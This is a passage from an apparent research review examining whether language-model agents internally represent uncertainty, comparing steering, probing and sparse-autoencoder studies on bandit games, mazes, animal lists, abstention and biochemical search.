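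The comparison between inserting text and editing hidden states is uneven. An inserted sentence changes every layer at all of its token positions, and it names the desired move immediately before the choice. The hidden-state edits changed up to 12 tokens in traces with a median length of 1,480, and the model could still use all the unedited tokens when forced to choose. Okcu and colleagues had no positive control for this model, and they say their results don't show that the representation is causally unused.

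Another difference is that these edits were meant to change which move the agent chose, while EAST's were meant to change how undecided it was. An edit could reduce the probability of "up" from 0.95 to 0.40 and still leave it the most likely move, so counting switched moves would show no effect. The failed edits therefore don't directly contradict EAST.

### Switching between groups of animals

Leckie and colleagues found much stronger positive results in their study of animal lists. They tested five small open-weight models and counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the previous one. To find a direction for switching, they took the hidden state just before each animal, reduced it to 30 dimensions, and fitted a logistic probe to predict whether a switch came next. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe at the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.72 on categories left out of the training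 data.

The hidden state moved further along this direction as the model named more animals from a group, until it switched to another group. The researchers compare this increase to activity in the human brain during the same task. The increase could also reflect a count of the animals named since the last switch, for the same reason that EAST's vector could partly reflect the round number.

To test the direction's effect, they added it to one layer at a time while the model wrote its list. Most pushes were half as long as a typical hidden state. The controls were random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the switching direction. These are some of the resulting switch rates:

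| Model and layer | No push | Towards switching | Random control | Away from switching | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 26 | 29% | 70% | 29% | 7% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 29% | 75% | 34% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 14 | 35% | 83% | 23% | 0% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 14 | 54% | 59% | 73% | 33% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 32% | 42% | 45% | 52% | 56% |

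The first row is what we would expect if the model used the direction. The two pushes had large and opposite effects, and the random vectors did almost nothing. But at layer 20 of the same model, both pushes made switches more common, which looks more like disruption. Llama-3.1-8B was especially sensitive to disruption. In the tests of positive steering, random vectors raised its switch rate at every layer, and no push away from switching got the rate below 28%.

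Even in the best case, some of the fall to 7% may come from repetition, which adds no switches, rather than from a more thorough search of one group. In the published example from layer 26, the model was pushed away from switching, and its list kept returning to cows, pigs and goats, although the prompt asked for different animals.

The direction may also be related to uncertainty about the next token. In all five models, an animal that began a new group had a lower probability just before the model wrote it than an animal that continued the old group. The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state in an earlier layer is likely to lead to. Switches became more likely as fewer unnamed animals from the current group remained among the lens's top 25 words. So the direction may represent that the current group is running out of unnamed animals, which is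 a good reason to switch but isn't the same as being undecided about whether to switch. For example, a model that changes groups after every animal could be quite certain that it will switch.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between answering a question and declining, which ought to depend on uncertainty. They first had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and recorded the probability of each chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

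GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. When its confidence in the first round was 0.1 higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain in the second. The researchers also measured each question's difficulty by having GPT-4o answer it 20 times with the options in different orders. Difficulty did little to help predict abstention once they accounted for the model's confidence. This is evidence against the worry that such signals only reflect how hard a task is, although confidence still left most of the variation in abstaining unexplained. The researchers dropped Llama-3.1-70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

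To test causation, they steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. They built the steering vector from 25 questions with a large margin between the best answer and the abstain option, and 25 with a small one. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. The pushes were at most 6% of the size of the hidden state, much smaller than most of those in the animal study. Since opposite pushes had opposite effects, general damage to the network probably doesn't explain the result.

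It is less clear that the vector represents confidence. In the large-margin group, the average probabilities were 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the small-margin group, they were 0.29 and 0.27. The vector therefore separates cases where the model is much more likely to give its best answer than to abstain from cases where the two are about equally likely. A vector that represented only a preference for answering over abstaining would also separate these cases. Like the tool-call vector, it may just switch the model between two actions.

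Kumaran and colleagues address this question with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model acts on its confidence. But Gemma always chose its most likely option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining had the highest probability. The measure of the confidence shift includes that probability, so it is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain.

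The accuracy figures also fit a general shift in willingness to answer. When steered most strongly towards low confidence, the model answered a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered most strongly towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If the steered model had chosen carefully which questions to answer, we would expect a bigger difference in accuracy.

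To separate the two readings, the researchers could build the steering vector from the first round, where the model had no option to abstain, and add it in the second. If this changed how often the model abstained, the vector couldn't be a direction for abstaining. They decided against this test because they thought a steering vector should come from the context where it will be used.

### When removing a feature breaks the agent

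An older study shows that an intervention can have a huge effect and still be hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a game where players combine elements to discover new ones. In 500 attempts, Llama-3.1-70B discovered 25 elements on average and people discovered 42. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, discovered 177.

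The researchers distinguished two reasons for choosing an element. One was empowerment, an estimate of how many further discoveries the element could lead to. The other was uncertainty, which they based on how often the player had used the element:

U = √(ln T / (t + 1))

Here T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number that used this element. After 100 attempts, an element the player has never used scores 2.15, and one used nine times scores 0.68. The score measures novelty and depends only on the record of past attempts, so two agents with the same record get the same score even if one is certain of its next choice and the other is undecided.

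Pan and colleagues looked for uncertainty and empowerment inside Llama-3.1-70B by training sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe a hidden state as a combination of features. The feature that correlated best with uncertainty (0.73) was in layer 2, and the one that correlated best with empowerment (0.55) was in layer 72. The features that best predicted the model's choices were also in the earliest layers. They suggest that the model decides before it has worked out empowerment, hence "too fast" in the paper's title. But an early correlation with the choice doesn't show that the model has already decided, because if a model tends to choose rarely used elements, its choices will correlate with any feature that tracks use, whatever layer that feature is in.

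When the researchers set the uncertainty feature to zero, most of the model's attempts became invalid, leaving too few valid ones to analyse its strategy. Even small changes to the feature disrupted play. The researchers conclude that the feature has a fundamental role in the task, but the model may simply have lost track of the game. An attempt is invalid when it uses an element the player doesn't have, and a feature that tracks how often an element appears in the record may also help the model keep track of which elements are available. Removing the feature in layer 2 also affects every later layer.

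The smaller Llama-3.1-8B was more informative because it still made enough valid attempts to analyse. Setting its uncertainty feature to zero made its choices depend much less on novelty, but it also made the model play much worse. The paper doesn't report the effect of zeroing a random feature from the same layer. Setting the uncertainty feature to its average value would have been less disruptive, since zero may be far from the values the later layers normally receive.

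### Knowing what to do and not doing it

A model may fail to act on information even after writing it down. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B play a bandit game using UCB. This algorithm scores each arm by adding its average payoff to a bonus that shrinks each time the arm is tried. The prompt told the model to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and then act on them.

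The model's calculations identified the right arm 87% of the time. Even then, it chose the best of the arms it had already tried in 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction) and the arm with the highest score overall in only 21%. These two choices differ only when an untried arm has the highest score, so the model failed to explore even though it had calculated that it should.

In the maze, by contrast, one inserted sentence usually determined the move. The two results are compatible because that sentence named a move and called it correct just before the choice, while a model given a table of scores has to draw the conclusion itself. Okcu and colleagues also found three cases where the agent walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked.

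An agent's action entropy can also fall for reasons unrelated to evidence. Schmied and colleagues built game histories from random choices and repeated the last action up to 100 times. Gemma 2 2B became more certain of an action the more often it appeared, even when its payoff was poor, and chose the most frequent action 96% of the time. The 27B model chose it only 14% of the time, and became less certain as the repetitions increased. Low entropy in a weak agent may therefore largely reflect copying. This matters for experiments like EAST's, where an agent that keeps pressing one button fills its prompt with examples of that choice.

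Schmied and colleagues narrowed the gap between knowing and doing by fine-tuning the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results in the game. After 30,000 updates, the 2B model tried 12% more of the available arms. An extra reward for untried arms raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. But the biggest improvement came from making the agent try every arm once at the start. The 27B model then played almost as well as UCB, which shows that these models could use evidence fairly well once they had it.

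### Why some edits worked and others didn't

The edits differ in so many ways that it is worth setting them side by side:

| Study | Target of the edit | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahn and colleagues | How undecided the agent is | Every token of the response | Higher action entropy |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Answering or abstaining | Last token before the answer | Abstention changed from 66.5% to 7.0% |
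| Leckie and colleagues | Switching groups or staying | One layer while writing the list | Large effects in some models and layers |
| Okcu and colleagues | Which move to make | Last 12 tokens of the reasoning | No better than a random direction |
| Pan and colleagues | Novelty of an element | One early feature | Mostly invalid attempts in the larger model |

Of these vectors, only EAST's came from action entropy. The vectors for abstaining and for switching groups came from contrasts between two kinds of behaviour, and the researchers measured how often each behaviour occurred. The success of these two vectors is good evidence that models use representations of what they are about to do, but weaker evidence that they use a representation of how undecided they are. When G. and Lindsey steered directly along a curve for next-token entropy, the output entropy hardly changed.

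The timing of the edit probably matters as well. EAST steered each response from its first token. In the quiz, the model answered with a single number, so no reasoning came between the edit and the choice. In many of the maze traces, the edit came after the agent had written most or all of its case for a move, and it left that text in place. Zur and colleagues saw the same thing in algebra problems, where steering stopped working once the model had written the word "loss". If timing explains the failure in the maze, adding the same direction from the first token of the reasoning should work better.

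The maze agent would also be good for testing uncertainty itself. Researchers could fit a linear direction for decisiveness, add and subtract it throughout the reasoning, and record the probabilities of all four moves. If the agent uses the direction as a measure of how decided it is, steering towards indecision should bring the four probabilities closer together, whichever move is most likely. It should also delay the commitment point and make the preferred move change more often along the way. If steering instead favours "right" in every maze position, the direction encodes a preference for that move. If steering has no effect even when applied from the first token, while a direction for a particular move works under the same conditions, the method would be a much less likely explanation for the failure.

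## Does a spread of likely actions amount to uncertainty?

An agent can choose at random without being in doubt, for example because it knows that two buttons give equal rewards. Its action entropy is then high even though it has no epistemic uncertainty, meaning ignorance that more evidence would reduce. A direction in the hidden states could therefore track and control action entropy perfectly and still be only weakly related to what the agent knows.

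### One set of beliefs, several entropies

Suppose an agent has pressed each of two buttons five times. Button 1 has averaged 103 points and Button 2 has averaged 100. Payoffs have a standard deviation of 10, as in the EAST games. The agent knows this and started with a flat prior, which treats every possible average as equally plausible. Its belief about the true gap between the buttons is then a bell curve centred on 3 points, with a standard deviation of √(100/5 + 100/5), or 6.3. The probability that Button 1 really is better is the share of that curve above zero:

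P(Button 1 is better) = Φ(3 / 6.3) ≈ 0.68

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The way the agent turns beliefs into choices determines how much its actions reflect this doubt. An agent using Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, draws one plausible average for each button from its beliefs and presses the button with the higher draw. It chooses Button 1 on 68% of presses, so its action entropy is about 0.63 nats. A greedy agent with the same beliefs always presses the button that is probably better, so its entropy is zero. An agent that is certain the buttons are equally good and picks one at random has the maximum entropy, 0.69 nats.

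Now suppose the averages are the same but come from 50 presses of each button. The probability that Button 1 is better rises to 0.93. The table also includes a softmax agent, whose log-odds of pressing Button 1 are a quarter of the gap between the two averages:

| Agent | Entropy after 5 presses each | Entropy after 50 presses each |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
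| Softmax | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Knows the buttons are equal | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Only the Thompson sampler's choices become less random as evidence accumulates. After five presses, the softmax agent has almost the same entropy as the Thompson sampler, but its entropy reflects the size of the gap, not how certain the agent is about it.

An agent can act on its uncertainty without any randomness. Suppose both buttons have an average reward of 100, but Button 1 has been pressed nine times and Button 2 only once. UCB will always press Button 2 next, because the less tested button gets a larger uncertainty bonus. Its action entropy is zero, even though it chose Button 2 entirely because of uncertainty.

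Action entropy can serve as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty only if the agent's choice probabilities follow its beliefs about which action is best, by the same rule in every situation we compare. Thompson sampling meets this condition, as does any rule that sharpens or flattens those beliefs by a fixed amount. Greedy agents, UCB, softmax over average payoffs and indifferent agents don't. Even for a Thompson sampler, entropy measures only uncertainty about which action is best. If one button is clearly better, the agent can have very low entropy and still be very uncertain about how much either button pays.

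### What rule do language models follow?

There is little reason to assume that entropy followed justified doubt in the games that supplied EAST's vector. The two buttons in those games were identical. If both had received equal numbers of presses, the calculated probability that Button 1 was better would have been equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however long the game lasted. A Thompson sampler's entropy, averaged over many such games, would have stayed at 0.5 nats. But the entropy of the agent that Rahn and colleagues studied fell quickly. In the transcript where the agent settled on Button 1 after four presses, the scores justified only a 0.69 probability that Button 1 was better, which would give a Thompson sampler an entropy of 0.62 nats.

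The agent may still have been certain, given its own beliefs. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, stress that uncertainty is a property of an observer's beliefs, which may rest on a wrong model of the world. If the agent had assumed that payoffs have a standard deviation of 2, the same four presses would have justified a probability of 0.99. Low entropy would then reflect real but misplaced confidence. To distinguish such confidence from a greedy rule, researchers would have to measure the agent's beliefs separately from its choices, for example by asking it to estimate the probability that each button is better.

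The rule that links beliefs to choices can differ between models and even between settings of one model. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a rule of this form to the final choices in their game, leaving aside extra terms for memory and bias:

π(a) ∝ p(a)^κ

Here p(a) is the probability the agent assigns to button a being the one that usually shows red, and π(a) is the probability that the agent names it. If κ is 1, the agent names button a with probability p(a). If κ is very large, it always names the most probable button, and if κ is 0, it ignores the evidence. For the beliefs in the example above, raising κ from 1 to 3 would cut the entropy of π from 0.63 to 0.31 nats.

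Extended reasoning usually raised κ. In one example game, gpt-oss-20b's fitted choice probabilities for the same evidence were sharply peaked at high reasoning effort and nearly flat at low effort. The low-effort fit also had a poorer memory for recent evidence, but the flatness came mainly from its lower κ. Action entropy can therefore be a misleading way to compare knowledge across models or reasoning settings.

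### Probes for epistemic uncertainty

Researchers have also looked for epistemic uncertainty directly in hidden states, mostly for next-token predictions and factual answers. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a larger model as a substitute for the truth. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one right continuation, so a model's uncertainty about it comes from a lack of knowledge and is epistemic. "Vänern is" has many reasonable continuations, so some uncertainty would remain however much the model learned. This irreducible uncertainty is called aleatoric.

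One study selected tokens on which a small model was unsure, then ran the same text through a larger one. If the larger model was nearly certain, the small model's uncertainty was labelled epistemic. If the larger model was about as unsure, it was labelled aleatoric. A linear probe on LLaMA 7B, with labels from the 65B version, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles. The best threshold on the small model's entropy reached only 0.54. That baseline was weak by design, because all the tokens had entropies between 2 and 3 bits (about 1.4 to 2.1 nats). The narrow range also makes the probe's result interesting, because the probe had to rely on something other than the amount of entropy.

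The probe also reached 0.79 on code without retraining. The task was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers left out the tokens between the two groups. When they included those tokens, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

They also tested for ignorance without a probe. They completed a copy of the text with one of the small model's guesses, put that copy before the original text, and checked whether the model then repeated the guess. A model that lacks the relevant fact should copy the guess, while one that knows many continuations are possible should not. This separated the groups with an AUROC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B, but it didn't work for the Pythia models.

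Neither method would detect the ignorance that matters in the button game. A larger model couldn't tell from the same ten scores which button is better either, so this labelling scheme would count the agent's doubt as aleatoric. Yet the agent can reduce that doubt by pressing the buttons again. The classification therefore depends on whether we imagine a better-informed model or an agent that can gather more evidence.

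In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) found that linear probes trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly seldom carry over between subjects. They trained one probe for each of 16 sets of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 58% to 76%. The directions from different sets were mostly close to orthogonal, and a probe trained on one set usually did little better than chance on another. Sets of maths problems were an exception, and probes transferred better in models trained to follow instructions.

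Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several types of uncertainty. But the labels record errors, so the probes may have learned what makes a question hard in each subject. Orthogonal weights are weak evidence of separate representations, because two probes can use different coordinates that carry the same information. The probes' failure to transfer is stronger evidence, and counts against a single linear readout of whether the model is likely to be wrong.

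### The ensemble study

The most recent comparison is much less favourable to probes. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, define epistemic uncertainty as the part of a model's prediction loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. For a well-calibrated model, average next-token entropy is the sum of two parts:

average entropy = unavoidable randomness + information the model fails to use

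A single entropy value doesn't show how much of it comes from each part. One way to estimate the second part is to train several models separately and measure how much their predictions disagree, which the paper calls spread. If one model gives a 99% probability that Vänern is in Sweden and another gives 99% to Norway, each has low entropy, but at least one of them lacks the fact. The method can't detect facts that all the models lack. If both models give each country 50%, their predictions agree perfectly, even though neither model has the fact.

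Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model in place of the perfect predictor and measured how far each smaller model's predictions were from it. They then tried to predict this distance on new text from spread, from one model's entropy, and from a linear probe on its hidden states, adapted from the method of Ahdritz and colleagues. For the largest models they tested in four public families, the R² values were:

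| Family | Spread | Entropy | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

A perfect prediction would score 1, and always predicting the average would score 0. The probe did worse than entropy in every family, and in three of the four it did worse than always predicting the average.

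The last hidden state must contain the information in the entropy column, but the probe failed to extract it. The probe had to learn a weight for every coordinate of the hidden state from only 1,152 positions in the text, while the entropy predictor had two numbers to fit. Entropy is also a nonlinear function of the hidden state. With more data or stronger limits on the weights, the probe might have done much better.

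The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Ahdritz and colleagues used the probe to sort clear cases with similar entropies, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used it to predict a number at every sampled position. Still, the newer result suggests that a high AUROC on selected tokens doesn't establish that a probe can reliably measure ignorance. Spread did best in all four families, but it has to be measured across several models, so an agent that runs on one model can't use it. Both studies tested next-token prediction in ordinary text, not an agent's choice of action.

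### Writing about exploration without exploring

A model that writes that it is unsure and wants to explore may not choose exploratory actions. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on searching for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions in seven datasets. In each round, a model saw the results so far and chose a small batch of new experiments. With reasoning switched on, the models wrote about exploring in 92% of their traces.

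To test whether the reasoning models explored, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the same results. It gave each untested candidate a predicted value and an uncertainty. The reasoning models chose candidates with lower uncertainty than those chosen by any comparison strategy that used these predictions, even a purely greedy one. The reasoning models' choices also stayed close to candidates already listed in the prompt.

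The researchers also had another language model score how strongly each trace expressed an intention to explore. After adjusting for the stage of the search, they found that this score was unrelated to how new or rare the chosen candidates were, and only weakly related to how much new search space the choices covered.

Akke and colleagues think this happens because the models can't work out which options are uncertain, not because they don't intend to explore. This fits the finding that explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of the measures of exploration. Giving them a tool that reported the statistical model's uncertainty moved their choices about halfway towards those of strategies that seek uncertainty. When the researchers also removed the past results from the prompt, the choices became about as uncertainty-seeking as those of Thompson sampling. But without those results,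 the models depended much more on candidates suggested by the tool, so these suggestions may explain some of the change.

The claim about intention is harder to support than the claim about competence. A model that had only learned to mention exploration because it is a standard phrase in scientific writing would also mention it in nearly every trace and then choose familiar candidates. The study also measures uncertainty with a statistical model that lacks the language models' knowledge of chemistry, so the two kinds of model may assign different uncertainty to the same candidate. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the language models stayed close to past results even when the prompt replaced the chemistry with meaningless categories.

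Either way, we can't read tentative thoughts as a measure of uncertainty. This weakens part of the case for EAST, which made an agent's thoughts more tentative and its actions more varied. More varied actions aren't enough to show a response to ignorance either, because an agent can vary its choices without favouring the options it knows least about. Rahn and colleagues could test this with prompts where the two buttons have the same average but very different numbers of presses. If steering makes the agent more concerned about what it doesn't know, it should mostly raise the probability of the less tested button. If steering only makes choices more random, it should move the probabilities towards 50% whichever button has the longer record.

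### What would count as representing uncertainty?

Philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed standards for claims like this one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state of a language model deserves to be called a belief. They propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy means that the beliefs we read out are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
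- Coherence means that they fit together logically and don't change when we rephrase a sentence.
- Uniformity means that one method of reading them works across subjects.
- Use means that the model relies on the state, in the way it would rely on a belief, to decide what to write.

No single requirement is enough. An earlier study tested probes that classified statements as true or false. Adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" lowered their accuracy on a set of common facts from above 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also insufficient, because a probe that tracks "true and easy to verify online" can be almost as coherent as one that tracks "true".

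Walker and colleagues compare studies of uncertainty in the brain by four criteria: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Three of them overlap with the requirements for beliefs. For a signal of action uncertainty, the two lists together amount to five demands:

| Standard | Demand on the signal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, sensitivity | It predicts action entropy on new prompts | Probes predicted related quantities in algebra problems and one maze, but EAST reports no prediction |
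| Specificity | It doesn't merely follow the round, the difficulty or the tone of the text | EAST has no control for the round number |
| Coherence | It gives matching values for equivalent descriptions of a choice | No direct test in the EAST, algebra or maze studies |
| Uniformity, invariance | One readout works across tasks and causes of doubt | EAST's vector transferred between two very similar games |
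| Use, functionality | Changing it changes behaviour as its meaning predicts | EAST raised action entropy, but nobody has shown that it made the agent seek information |

It would be easy to test whether a readout of uncertainty is coherent. Suppose an agent presses Button 1 half the time and Buttons 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each. Its action entropy is 1.04 nats. We can also split the choice into two steps. The agent first chooses whether to press Button 1, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If it doesn't, it chooses between Buttons 2 and 3, which also has an entropy of 0.69 nats but happens only half the time. The total is again 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 1.04 nats. If a prompt presents the choice in two steps and the agent still presses each button with the same probability, the readouts for the two steps, weighted in the same way, should add up to the readout for the one-step choice.

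A test of invariance should vary the source of uncertainty, as well as switching from buttons to slot machines. Walker and colleagues list several sources, including ambiguous input, random noise and a lack of data. In a button game, researchers could make the instructions ambiguous, increase the noise in the payoffs or show fewer results. A general signal of uncertainty should respond to all three. Even probes for the choices themselves can fail a milder test of invariance. Guiomar and colleagues could decode gpt-oss-20b's choices from its hidden states at both levels of reasoning effort, but probes trained at one level failed almost completely at the other.

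Neuroscientists also start from different assumptions about what they are looking for. Walker and colleagues call an approach correlational if researchers estimate uncertainty from the input or from behaviour and look for activity that varies with that estimate. EAST is correlational in this sense and uses action entropy as its behavioural estimate. The novelty score from Little Alchemy 2 is an estimate from the input, since it depends only on past attempts. In a code-driven approach, researchers start with a hypothesis about how the brain represents something, such as the angle of a line, and derive the uncertainty from that representation.

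For a button-pressing agent, a code-driven study would first look for the agent's estimate of each button's average payoff and the precision of that estimate. Researchers could use these to calculate the probability that Button 1 is better, then compare it with how often the agent presses Button 1. If the two matched, action entropy would follow from the agent's beliefs. If the agent always pressed the same button despite uncertain beliefs, its rule for choosing would explain the low entropy.

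### Is tracking indecision enough?

Defenders of the original claim can reply that these requirements are too strict, because Rahn and colleagues wrote about uncertainty over actions, not over payoffs. On this deflationary reading, a signal represents how settled the agent is if it rises when the agent is undecided, falls when the agent is decided, and makes the agent more or less decided when we change it. It doesn't matter whether the indecision comes from ignorance, indifference or a habit of varying one's choices.

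This is a reasonable reading of the phrase, and neuroscientists take a similar possibility seriously. In *Representations of uncertainty*, Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021) ask whether the brain represents uncertainty throughout perception or only at the level of decisions. They see advantages in representing it throughout perception but conclude that there isn't enough behavioural evidence that the brain does so. A language model might likewise represent how close a decision is without representing why it is close.

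One difficulty is that a signal would also pass if it only set the amount of randomness. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a criterion from the philosopher Harding, that a representation must be able to misrepresent. A volume knob controls how loud a radio is, but it can't be wrong about the loudness. A signal at the end of an agent's prompt could be wrong, for example if it indicated indecision when the agent's later reasoning almost always led to Button 2. Researchers could check for such errors by comparing the signal with 25 sampled actions. If they found some, and the agent behaved as though the signal were right, such as by reasoning for longer before an easy choice, it would be more natural to call the signal a representation.

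The deflationary reading also supports fewer conclusions. We couldn't assume that an agent with a high signal needs more information, or that an agent with a low one has good reason to be confident. For example, after pressing each button five times, the greedy agent would have a low signal but a 32% chance of having picked the worse button.

An experiment could test whether a given signal reflects uncertainty over actions or doubt about the buttons. Each prompt would state every button's average payoff and number of presses in a single line, so that prompts with five presses and fifty presses are the same length. Researchers would keep only the prompts where the agent chooses the same button every time at both counts, with enough samples to rule out small differences in entropy. As the number of presses rises, a signal of uncertainty over actions should stay the same, while a signal of doubt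 about the buttons should fall.
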